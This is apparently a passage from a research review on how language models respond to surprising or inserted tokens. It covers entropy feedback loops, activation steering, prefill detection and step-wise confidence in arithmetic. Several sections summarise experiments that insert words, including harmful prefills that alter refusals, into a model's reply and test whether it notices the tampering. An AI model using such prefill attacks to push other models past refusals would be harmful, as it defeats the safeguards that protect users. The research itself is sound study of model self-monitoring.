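The left side is the relative change in entropy, (H′ − H)/H, so −0.1 means a 10% drop. On the right, (S − H)/H is the excess surprise divided by the entropy. The sensitivity, a, measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise. The intercept, β, is the relative change in entropy after a token with no excess surprise.

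The sensitivity was similar in all three settings. The intercept was near zero for web text in both models and strongly negative for chat.

The next table works through the equation for a context with an entropy of 2 nats. The values a = 0.2 and β = 0 or −0.3 are illustrative and do not come from the experiment.

| Probability of the token | Surprisal | New entropy, β = 0 | New entropy, β = −0.3 |
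|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.74 | 1.14 |
| 13.5% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 2.98 | 2.38 |

Multiplying the equation by H and rearranging it gives a form that is easier to interpret:

H′ ≈ (1 − a + β)H + aS

When β is zero, the new entropy is a weighted average of the old entropy and the surprisal of the latest token. With a = 0.2, the old entropy has a weight of 80% and the surprisal 20%. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and the only alternative has 0.001, sampling the alternative would raise the entropy from 0.008 to about 1.4 nats, roughly the entropy of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

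The response would be much weaker for a typical damaging token sampled in Ko and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B solutions, which has a surprisal of about 1.6 nats. If the entropy was 1 nat beforehand, the same illustrative sensitivity would raise it only to 1.12 nats. Entropy should hardly rise after a wrong token that was the model's top choice, such as GPT-4's false "No" about prime numbers.

Another problem with the fit is that H appears on both sides, which can create a relationship where none exists. Suppose S and H′ are both 1 nat in two contexts, but H is 0.5 nats in the first and 2 nats in the second. The relative excess surprise and the relative change in entropy are then both 1 in the first context and −0.5 in the second. These two points lie on a line with a slope of 1, even though the appended tokens were equally surprising and the new entropies were the same. Comparisons within one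 context avoid this problem because H is fixed, but Asvin G. and Lindsey's fit pools many contexts, so some of the measured sensitivity may be an artefact.

### Why the intercept is negative in chat

One would expect β to be near zero for a model trained on human text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the average surprisal of human-written passages under models from four families and found that it stayed mostly level or fell slightly from the beginning of a passage to the end. If β were −0.3 on such text, ten ordinary tokens would cut the model's entropy to 3% of its starting value, and the model would soon be far too confident.

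In chat, the instruct model's topic is often set before its first token. Asvin G. and Lindsey had the instruct and base models answer eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each. For every request, the instruct model chose its most common topic much more often than the base model did. If the plan already exists, the first word of the reply can remove most of the remaining uncertainty about the wording, even when that word is only as surprising as expected. Asvin G. and Lindsey see the fall in entropy as part of a wider pattern in which a post-trained model recognises text that it is producing.

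The negative intercept may be due at least partly to the token's position rather than the chat format. The chat test always changed the first token of a reply, which may constrain what follows more than a word in the middle of a passage does. Testing tokens later in the reply would separate the two effects. The intercept can't stay strongly negative throughout a reply, because entropy would fall almost to zero within a sentence or two.

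### Finding surprise in the activations

The single-token test shows only inputs and outputs, so it can't rule out that "built" raises entropy because of its meaning rather than because it is surprising. The next word can be easy to predict after an unlikely word and hard to predict after a likely one. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore looked for a signal of surprise in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes at each position.

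The researchers ran the models over text and recorded the activations. They grouped the positions into bins by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, then averaged the activations in each bin to get a centroid. At layer 21, the centroids formed a curve along which surprisal increased steadily, with either 20 or 40 bins.

The researchers repeated the procedure for seven other quantities, including excess surprise, the entropy of upcoming predictions, and running averages over several tokens. All seven produced ordered curves. The researchers also compared the base model on web text, the instruct model on the same text, and the instruct model on its own replies.

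On web text, the two models represented surprise in broadly the same way. The average cosine similarity between matching centroids was between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity except the entropy of the distribution from which the latest token came, where it was 0.07. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

When the instruct model wrote its own replies, all eight similarities to the base model were negative, between −0.06 and −0.38. The curves now pointed in different directions, but most kept their shape. Six of the eight, including the one for the latest token's surprise, scored at least 0.79 on a 0-to-1 measure that is unaffected by rotation. A detector fitted to surprise on web text would therefore probably measure surprise incorrectly in the same model's replies.

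### Steering the surprise signal

An ordered curve shows that the activations contain information about surprise, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the activations directly, a technique called steering. They took the difference between one bin's centroid and the overall average, and added half of it to the activations in layers 0 to 39, the first half of the network. The text stayed the same, so the model processed an ordinary token while its activations moved toward those that normally follow a surprising or an unsurprising one.

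Steering toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. This happened with centroids from both the base model and the instruct model's own replies, in contexts with different starting entropies. Each comparison used ten contexts.

The researchers could also lower entropy by pushing the activations toward low surprise. This matters because damage to the activations might make a network less certain, but would be unlikely to make it more certain every time they pushed in that direction.

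As a control, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they steered along the curve for the entropy of the upcoming prediction, which might be expected to affect that entropy most directly. The bins on this curve ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats, but moving from one end to the other changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. Over a comparable range, steering on surprise changed the entropy by about as much as the difference between the bins. The network's representation of surprise therefore appears to influence its uncertainty much more than its representation of that uncertainty does. The two experiments were not fully matched, though, because steering along the entropy curve was stronger and covered only layers 4 to 20.

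The single-token test and the steering results together are good evidence that Llama-3.1-70B registers an unlikely token and that this affects its next prediction. The base model does this too, so the ability doesn't depend on training as an assistant. Predicting human text is probably enough to teach it, since a passage that has just contained one odd word is more likely than most to contain another.

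### What remains at later positions

Suppose the sampler draws an odd token at position 50. The activations at that position reflect how surprising the token was. Asvin G. and Lindsey included the previous token's surprise among their eight quantities to test whether the activations at position 51, after the model has read another token, still reflect it.

A trace did remain, because the centroids for it also formed an ordered curve. On web text, the instruct model's curve resembled the base model's. In the instruct model's own replies, the curve changed shape, scoring 0.23 on the measure that ignores rotation. Information about an odd token therefore remains available for at least one more step, but the network arranges it differently when it writes as an assistant.

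The centroids are averages over many positions, so their order does not show that a detector could identify an odd previous token from a single position. Part of the trace may also reflect the entropy of the next prediction instead of surprise, because an odd token raises that entropy and the network represents it too.

The surprise signal is present by layer 21, so higher layers at position 50 could store it in the key–value cache for use many tokens later. Position 51 therefore doesn't have to carry it in its own activations.

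The activations also contain running averages of surprise and entropy, which can keep a fading record of a longer stretch of text and affect later judgements. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, steered the same instruct model along an entropy direction and changed how readily it claimed a short summary as its own. The part of that direction associated with a running average over earlier text produced about 90% of the effect. Steering the tokens before the summary caused the strongest changes, and steering only the summary's own tokens never made the model claim a human's text.

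A few unexpected words can also have a lasting effect on entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey started a reply with a short prefill such as "Haggis is", either after a request to describe haggis or after an open request to think of a food, for which the model would usually have chosen something else. Over tokens 6 to 300 of the reply, the instruct model's entropy was higher after the open request for all eight pairs of prompts. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a reply that could otherwise have been about anything. The effect in the instruct model doesn't require a memory of the first surprise, since the reply stays on the unplanned topic throughout.

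Surprise can fade as the model adapts to the text. G. had the instruct model answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, and measured the surprisal of each answer under a generic assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high as under the original role. By token 80, the gap had narrowed considerably, because once the context contains enough pirate talk, another nautical phrase is no longer unexpected. A model that has read past an odd token may likewise start to treat it as part of the text's subject, which would help the model build on the token but not repair it.

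### The entropy feedback loop

Drawing one unlikely token can make another more likely, because surprise raises entropy, which flattens the next distribution and puts more probability in its tail. If the sampler then draws a second unlikely token, entropy rises again. A series of predictable tokens has the opposite effect, lowering entropy and making the text even more predictable.

Whether entropy tends to rise or fall depends on how the average surprisal of the drawn tokens compares with the entropy. At temperature 1 without truncation, the two are equal. If β is also zero, the expected entropy after the next draw equals the current entropy, so the average stays level however long the text becomes. Other temperatures change the average surprisal. For example, if one token has a probability of 90% and another has 10%, the entropy is 0.33 nats. The average surprisal of the drawn token is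 0.13 nats at temperature 0.5, 0.33 at temperature 1 and 0.52 at temperature 1.5. Entropy should therefore fall at temperature 0.5 and rise at temperature 1.5.

Asvin G. and Lindsey checked part of this by having the base model continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures. Entropy stayed roughly flat along the text at temperature 1, but declined at lower temperatures as unsurprising tokens accumulated.

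In earlier work, *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found that surprisal drifted in both directions in a much smaller model, a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. With strict truncation, surprisal fell as the text grew longer and the model began to repeat itself, which they called the boredom trap. With loose truncation, surprisal rose and the text became incoherent, which they called the confusion trap. To prevent this, they added a control loop outside the network that compares each token's surprisal with a target, then allows fewer candidates if the token was too surprising or more if it was too predictable.

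The best evidence on excessively high temperatures comes from Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. As they raised the temperature, the average entropy of the generated text rose slowly and then jumped. Some increase was inevitable because a higher temperature flattens every distribution. To separate this from the effect of the sampled text, they had the model read its own greedy output at the same high temperatures and found that the entropy stayed low. Most of the jump must therefore have come from the tokens the model had already sampled, as expected from a feedback loop.

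Du and colleagues explain the jump with a simple model of error and recovery. Every token is either proper or improper, and p is the chance that the next one is improper. An improper token raises this chance to 1 − (1 − p)^α, and a proper one lowers it to p^α, though never below its starting value. They set α to 2. Ignoring the lower limit, the expected chance at the following step is

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × p² = 3p² − 2p³

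The expected value is smaller than p when p is below one half and larger when p is above it. For example, it falls from 20% to about 10% and rises from 80% to about 90%. The text therefore tends to recover when p is below one half and to get worse when p is above it.

Temperature determines how close the text starts to that point. The simulation by Du and colleagues has 10 proper tokens and 30,000 improper ones that score 10 points lower. If all the proper tokens have the same score, the starting chance of an improper token is 1% at temperature 0.8, 12% at 1, 42% at 1.2 and 58% at 1.3. Even from 12%, three improper tokens in a row would raise the chance to 64%. The simulation reproduces the jump in entropy, but it was designed to include both error growth and recovery, so the match shows only that such a process could explain the data. Truncation would prevent the runaway in this simulation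 by removing the improper tokens before sampling.

### Entropy that rises at temperature 1

The flat curve at temperature 1 conflicts with larger measurements. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that entropy rises along the generated text in GPT-2 and in an older recurrent network. Cao and colleagues found the same in base models with up to 72 billion parameters, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They sampled 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens per model and dataset. Entropy rose well above the average surprisal of human text, and the gap widened as the continuation went on.

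The number of samples could explain the disagreement, because a slow rise is hard to see in 20 continuations. An intercept of only 0.0005 would be nearly invisible in a test of single tokens, but entropy would still grow by 65% over 1,000 tokens. The disagreement could also arise because the response isn't quite linear, and a very surprising token raises entropy by more than the equation predicts.

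Cao and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind. They suppose that a token the model hardly ever saw in training can derail everything after it. In their simplified version, a model learns only how often each token occurs. It generates normally until it draws a token that it saw exactly once, and from then on it samples from a distribution with high entropy. There is no recovery, so average entropy rises in proportion to the chance of drawing such a token. With m training examples, that chance is approximately

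C × m^(1/α − 1)

Here C is a constant, and α (unrelated to the one in the error model) describes how quickly tokens become rarer down the frequency list. For ordinary text α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more training hardly helps, because a larger dataset always brings in new tokens that occur only once. For program code α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

The real models fit this pattern fairly well. Excess entropy shrank with model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 on encyclopedia articles and stories and about −0.3 on code. A model ten times larger would have about 11% less excess entropy on the articles and stories and about 50% less on code. Three datasets are too few to confirm the theory, and the measurements don't identify which tokens, if any, derailed the text. The single-token test supports the hypothesis's first step, that a surprising token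 immediately raises entropy, but not its assumption that the model stays derailed. In Chakrabarti's study of long factual answers, entropy fell halfway back to its earlier level within one token of the first unsupported claim.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowers entropy, in the largest models to below the level that would match human text, and makes models worse at predicting human text. Asvin G. and Lindsey also measured low entropy in assistant replies. They suggest that the loop may amplify the effect of training. In their account, more confidence produces more unsurprising tokens, which further lower the entropy of later predictions. The loop therefore normally pushes a chat model toward certainty, and an occasional unlikely token acts against this tendency.

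### The unknown route from surprise to entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey do not know how the surprise signal changes the output distribution. One candidate mechanism is a small group of "entropy neurons" in the last layers, which adjust how confident a prediction is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examined them in GPT-2 Small while the model read a 200-token sequence twice. Disabling the variation in one of these neurons cut entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model's predictions less confident.

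*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found almost the same entropy neurons in base models and their post-trained versions, and concluded that these neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. The neurons could still be part of the response to surprise, since the sensitivity a was also about the same in base and post-trained Llama. Nobody has shown that the surprise signal acts through them.

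The signal also doesn't explain the model's answers about whether its reply contained a prefill, which depend on a different mechanism.

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one model family. The single-token and steering experiments used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already well behind the strongest models when the study appeared in May 2026. The chat prompts were simple questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. An AI agent's context mixes its own words with web pages, files and program output, much of which it could not have predicted. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test whether the surprise from one odd token in the model's own output would still stand out there. The twenty ranks may also not reach the far tail, where a stray character has a probability below one in a million, so the size of the response to such a token is an extrapolation.

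## Asking a model whether words in its reply were its own

Llama-3.1-70B registers a surprising token internally, but it may not be able to report it to a user. The most direct test is to ask. Several groups have done this by inserting a word or phrase into a model's reply and then asking the model whether the text was its own. The odd tokens in these tests therefore come from an experimenter rather than from random sampling. Models often answer that the inserted text was not theirs, but researchers dispute what that answer is based on. It might depend on a record of what the model had been about to write, or only on evidence in the transcript that any other reader could use.

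### An out-of-place word

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the test on nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on unreleased variants trained to avoid refusals. The model is given a sentence such as "Wind chimes tinkled melodically on the porch" and is told to reply immediately with the word it thinks of. Lindsey fills in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answer that it was an accident.

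To find out what this answer depends on, Lindsey changed the activations without changing the text. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for 100 other words, and added the result to the activations at the sentence about the wind chimes, which comes before the supplied word. With the concept injected there, Opus 4.1 replied less often that the word was not its own. In one example, it accepted "bread" as its own, gave a made-up reason for the word, and then withdrew the reason as too strange.

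Lindsey included several controls:

- Some trials had no injection, which gave the normal rate of disowning.
- Others injected a different, randomly chosen concept at the sentence, to check that a disturbance alone did not change the answer.
- In a further set, the matching concept went in after the supplied word, at the follow-up question. This had no similar effect, so the concept has to be present before the word.
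- Lindsey also asked the model to repeat the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten it.

Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer disowned the word. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many other models showed smaller ones. The small effects deserve little weight, because Lindsey compared the models at whichever layer and injection strength worked best for each, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate the effect. With 50 trials, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. However, Lindsey measured each model against the stricter of two baselines, no injection or a random concept.

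Opus 4.1 was most likely to accept a supplied word as its own when the injection was slightly past the middle of the model's layers. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injecting at that layer did not make the model accept a supplied word, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

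Lindsey describes two ways a model could judge whether the word was its own. It could recompute what it would have said from the text alone, or it could retrieve the prediction it had already made. The injection changed the model's answer while the text stayed the same, which favors retrieval. An attention head could do this if its query represented the word in the reply and its key represented the word the model had been about to write. Lindsey calls such heads "concordance heads" and proposes them as a possible mechanism, but the experiments did not locate them.

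### A topic the model had not chosen

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested Llama-3.1-70B with longer and less absurd insertions, reusing the eight pairs of requests and the short prefills from their entropy test. Each pair had a specific request ("Describe haggis") and an open one ("Think of a food") with the same number of tokens. They took the first few tokens of the model's greedy answer to the specific request, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after the open request as a prefill. The wording was therefore the model's own, but the model would probably not have picked that topic.

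The researchers told the model there was a 50% chance that they had written, or "prefilled", the beginning of its reply. They instructed it to answer the request, analyze its answer for signs of prefilling, and end with a verdict. Just before the model gave its verdict, they measured the probability it assigned to "prefilled".

They then replaced the key–value cache entries for the tokens in the user's request with entries computed from the other request in the pair, and left the entries for the model's reply unchanged. The table shows the food example.

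| Request in the text | Start of the reply | Verdict before the patch | Request in the patched cache | Verdict after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think of a food" | "Haggis is" (prefill) | prefilled | "Describe haggis" | not prefilled |
| "Think of a food" | the model's own choice | not prefilled | "Describe haggis" | prefilled |

For the first row, Asvin G. and Lindsey used the five topics on which short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the patch, the probability of "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterward it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. For the second row, patching at some point in the reply caused a false alarm about text the model had written itself for all eight topics, but patching from the first generated token did so for only five. The result for all eight is weaker evidence than it sounds because the patching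 point was chosen to suit each topic.

The patch still flipped the verdict when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer and was about to begin the analysis. The model must therefore compare each word with its plan, or repeat that comparison, when it has to give a verdict. If it had relied on a result stored alongside the reply during writing, the verdict should have stayed the same, because the patch did not touch the reply's entries.

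Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the entries at the user's request as a stored intention. This is plausible because, in their other results, the instruct model usually settles on a topic before it writes its first token. On this account, the model treats "Haggis is" as foreign when its stored plan was to discuss something else, and as its own once the patch supplies a plan to discuss haggis.

### Why surprise does not decide the verdict

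High surprise is neither enough to make the model call a reply prefilled nor necessary for it, though it would have been a natural basis for the answer, since an off-plan topic also raises the model's entropy. The late patch leaves the reply's activations unchanged, including any trace of surprise at "Haggis", yet the model stops calling the text prefilled. In the false-alarm test, the model had sampled the reply itself, so the tokens were on average no more surprising than expected, but the model's answer changed to "prefilled".

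The researchers also tested directly whether the verdict depended on the directions that represent surprise and entropy. At each layer, they calculated how the patch changed the output of attention and split that change into the part along those directions and the remainder. Adding only the part along those directions did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder reproduced the patch's whole effect. The first result alone would be weak evidence, because a small piece of any patch might fail to flip a verdict. The second is stronger, because leaving out the surprise directions should have weakened the patch if the verdict depended on them.

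The model's explanations are a poor guide to what determines its verdict. The instructions suggested looking for unnatural phrasing and abrupt changes of style, and in one sample the model described its first sentence as "a bit more poetic" than usual before giving the verdict "prefilled". But in the patching tests, the verdict changed while the style of the answer stayed the same.

### Flagging a prefill and returning to one's own view

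A model may move away from text it didn't write even when it fails to report that text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured both behaviors with 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept the questions on which it gave the same answer to seven rewordings, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They then inserted text that argued for one option, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text was not its own.

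Detection means the model answers "not me", and resistance means its final choice differs from the option the inserted text supported. When that text went against the model's usual preference, resistance is repair only in a loose sense, because the model returns to its own view rather than to a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted texts the model flags and the share of its own texts it accepts. Random guessing would score 50% on average. Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was inserted. It never flagged its own text, so these scores mean it caught between about 10% and about 35% of the insertions.

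Detection and resistance had almost nothing to do with each other across the eight models, three positions and two directions of argument. The correlation between the two was 0.08. For Opus 4.5, many individual replies also showed one without the other:

| Position of the inserted text | Flagged it but followed it | Did not flag it but resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thinking before the answer | 11% | 25% |
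| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| An earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

But the correlation compares averages for whole test settings, so flagging and resisting could still go together within single replies. When text was inserted into its thinking, Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of cases and resisted in 48.6%. Subtracting the cases in the table leaves about 24% in which it did both. It resisted in roughly two-thirds of the replies it flagged and in fewer than two-fifths of the others.

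Part of that link may exist because resistance makes detection easier. Models were asked about authorship last, so if a model had already returned to its own view, the transcript contained a contradiction. Half of Opus 4.5's explanations for flagging an inserted earlier turn mentioned such a contradiction.

Detection and resistance depended mainly on different features of the text. Having another model reword the insertion without changing its argument multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it by 4.7, but had little consistent effect on resistance. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7. Four of the eight models hardly ever flagged anything, yet they too were much more likely to abandon the inserted position when it opposed their own, so models could return to their usual view without being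 able to report the insertion.

Accuracy also depends on how the model is asked. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing text in its thinking rose to 96%. When they dropped the explanation of prefilling and asked only whether it had written every word, accuracy fell in every setting. The headline figures therefore apply to one way of asking, and a less informative question could make the same model look almost unable to detect insertions.

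*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) found a larger effect of wording in open models. When asked Lindsey's question, Qwen3-14B claimed to have meant 12.7% of its replies with a harmful prefill and about 87% of those without one. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?" instead, it denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill. A model may therefore detect prefills when asked one question but not the other.

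### Would any reader give the same answer?

A person shown the sentence about wind chimes and the reply "bread" would also suspect a mistake. Human writing contains many apologies for slips of the tongue and messages sent to the wrong person, so a model trained to predict it should learn that a disclaimer often follows something out of place. If the model is only applying this pattern, its answer is a judgement about a transcript and isn't evidence about whether it has access to its own earlier states.

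Some of the evidence fits this view. Nguyen and colleagues limited their main comparison to requests where the prefill changed whether the model refused, and the reasons models gave for saying a reply wasn't theirs mostly concerned safety, so a reader could sort these replies by content. In the preference tests, Opus 4.5 cited an unusual structure in 97% of its explanations for flagging text in its thinking, mainly because answers to casual questions rarely include a visible block of thinking. Any reader familiar with Claude's replies could use the same clue.

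The cache patching rules out only the simplest version of the objection, in which the model judges the words of the reply alone. The model could still be comparing the reply with the request. The cache at the user's tokens holds the model's representation of the request, along with any plan the model had formed, so replacing "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis" changes the request available for that comparison. A stranger who saw the request "Describe haggis" would find nothing wrong with the reply "Haggis is" but would suspect interference if the reply were an essay on pizza, and the patch produced the same two verdicts.

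Lindsey's injection is better evidence, because the sentence stays in place and doesn't mention bread. It shows that the model's verdict uses activations from before the supplied word, not only the text. But the injected pattern comes from a moment when the model was about to discuss bread, so it could represent either "I am going to say bread" or "this passage has to do with bread". Even a reader who hadn't written the reply would find the word less odd if told that the passage had to do with bread.

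The two meanings are hard to separate when a model writes its own reply, because the sampler draws each token from the model's prediction. One test would be to inject the same concept before another speaker in the conversation says "bread", then ask the model whether that speaker meant to say it. If the injection changed the answer as much as it does for the model's own words, the model would be using its general expectations about text rather than anything specific to its own plans.

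Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran a control of this kind for Lindsey's other experiment, on injected thoughts. At many layers, an injection made Qwen3-235B answer "yes" about another model as often as about itself. At some layers it answered "yes" clearly more often about itself, and the researchers count only the results at those layers as evidence of introspection. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent control for supplied words.

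Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's opening "Ok." with a word such as "Bread." and asked whether it detected an injected thought. When nothing had been injected, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever answered yes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) swapped odd words into a text and asked three smaller models to locate an injection. They picked the odd word in only 0.87% to 11.13% of trials. These models evidently did not treat every strange word as a sign of tampering with their activations. However, the results do not answer the objection to Lindsey's supplied-word test, because that test asks about the word itself, which a reader can see.

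### Inserted words and sampled tokens

In Lindsey's test, the experimenter chose the supplied word from a list without regard to the model's probabilities. For many of the pairs, sampling would practically never have produced that word, whereas a sampled token is at least possible under the model's own distribution. "Haggis is" resembles a sampled token more closely, because haggis is a food the model could have chosen, but it is several tokens long and commits the whole reply to a topic.

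If a model says it didn't produce a word in its reply, it is correct when the word was inserted but not when the word was an unlucky draw from its own distribution. It could fairly call the unlucky draw an accident. But when the same token follows the same text, the model's input is identical in both cases, so it can't distinguish them even with full access to its own activations.

All a model can do is estimate which origin is more likely. Let π be the share of replies in which someone inserts a token at this point, q the chance that this person would choose this particular token, and p the probability the model gave it. For sampling at temperature 1 without truncation, the odds that someone inserted the token are

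odds = πq / [(1 − π)p]

Suppose p is 0.001 and q is 0.1. If half of all replies contain an insertion, as Asvin G. and Lindsey told their model, the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of an insertion. If only one reply in 100,000 contains one, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favor of a draw. A model that learned to answer in the first situation would wrongly attribute nearly every improbable token it drew in ordinary use to an insertion.

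Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms, which offers some reassurance on this point. Wang and colleagues generated its replies at temperature 1, so the text it accepted as its own must have included many tokens that were not its top choice. The same result suggests that it would not report most harmful draws either. The harmful tokens in Ko and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B solutions had an average probability of 20%, and a model has little basis for disowning such a plausible second choice.

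## Whether models remark on an error as they make it

Wang and colleagues asked Claude about inserted text only after it had finished its reply, when a wrong token may already have spoiled the answer. An immediate remark would be more useful, because a few words might still fix the error. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether four open models remark on their errors immediately in mathematics. The models had to state their confidence after every step, and it barely changed when they made a mistake. However, they corrected more of their mistakes when Theron replaced the stated confidence with a low value.

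### Confidence after every step

The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). Each wrote its solution in numbered steps. After each step, it gave a percentage for its confidence that the step was correct and another for its "on-track" confidence that everything so far was correct.

Theron sampled eight solutions per problem, 15,200 in all, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95. The analysis covers only problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its properly formatted attempts, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain the failures. All eight attempts started from the same prompt, so random sampling determined which ones went wrong. But the wrong step may not have been improbable, because a harmless-looking token sampled earlier can lead to a point where a false statement is the model's top choice. Theron did not analyze token probabilities, so the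 study can't show which wrong steps were improbable.

Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each solution. It received the problem, a reference solution and the model's steps, without the percentages. A step that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong result did not count as a new error. On 200 solutions from an existing benchmark, Opus 5.5 found the first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and correctly found no error in 97 of 100 sound ones. Theron also checked 30 solutions from the experiment without seeing Opus 5.5's verdicts and reached the same verdict on 28. Most of Opus 5.5's misses on flawed solutions were off by one step, which matters little because confidence was just as high in the neighbouring steps.

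The judge found errors in 2,017 solutions. Only 66 of them came from Phi-4, which solved most problems too reliably for them to qualify.

| Model | On-track confidence at first error | Errors with a drop of 10 points or more | Matched correct steps with such a drop | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.537 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% | 0.561 |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.525 |
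| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sound step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen step from the first error onward, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Theron compared only steps with the same number, because later steps are more likely to come after an error. Without this restriction, a rule based only on the step number would have scored between 0.69 and 0.74.

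Large drops in Llama's confidence were about twice as common at its errors as at matched correct steps, but more than 91% of its errors occurred without a large drop.

The percentages also didn't behave like probabilities. If each of five steps has a 95% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are right is 0.95^5, or 77%. Qwen's on-track figure stayed at about 95%, which at the first error was 9 points higher than its step figures implied. A model that nearly always writes the same number will score about 0.5 regardless of what it computes internally, so the table measures only what the models report.

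The models rarely remarked on the error either. Theron had them continue from the wrong step with their own percentages in place and searched the continuations for words such as "wait", "mistake" and "recalculate". Between 0.5% (Phi-4) and 7.7% (Llama) of continuations contained one. Qwen used such a word in only 1.4% of continuations but reached the right answer in 21.4%, so it must have corrected most of the errors without remarking on them, unless the judge had marked some harmless steps as errors.

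### Replacing the stated confidence

Theron then cut solutions off after the wrong step and replaced both percentages with 95%, 50% or 10%. In another condition, Theron kept the model's own figures and added a sentence after them to say that the step contained an error. To measure the harm done by unjustified doubt, Theron also put 95% or 10% after correct steps. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in the right answer.

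| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, told of error | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

After a wrong step, the lower figure raised the success rate by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The two conditions had the same format, so the gain must come from the number. The size of Phi-4's gain is uncertain because it is based on only 25 solutions.

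In a second version of the test, the prompt also told the model to re-examine earlier steps whenever its on-track figure was below 50%. With the figure set to 10%, success after a wrong step rose to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama, 9.4% for Mistral and 38.5% for Phi-4. But Llama also abandoned much of its valid work, and its success rate after correct steps fell from 76.2% with the 95% figure to 53.4% with the 10% figure.

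With this instruction and the 10% figure, the models used backtracking words about as often after correct steps as after wrong ones. Llama used them in 91.7% of continuations from correct steps and 92.3% of those from wrong ones. For Phi-4, both rates were 83.5%.

Injecting doubt therefore helps only if enough of it is justified. Let g be the gain after a wrong step, l the loss after a correct one, and π the share of warnings that point to a real error. The expected change in success is

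πg − (1 − π)l, which is positive when π > l / (g + l)

Without the extra instruction, Llama's gain was 10.2 points and its loss was 13.0, so at least 56% of the warnings would have to be right for the gains to offset the losses. Across all models and both versions of the prompt, this threshold ranged from 20.5% for Phi-4 to 81.4% for Mistral.

Drops in Llama's own confidence would probably not be accurate enough to serve as warnings. They occurred at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of correct steps. If one step in five were a first error, only about 35% of the drops would occur at one.

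Theron gives three possible reasons for the poor monitoring. Writing a step may bias a model toward continuing as if the step were true, the models may be too weak to check their reasoning, or they may register errors without expressing them as percentages. Showing a model its own steps in a new prompt would help distinguish these explanations, but Theron did not run that test.

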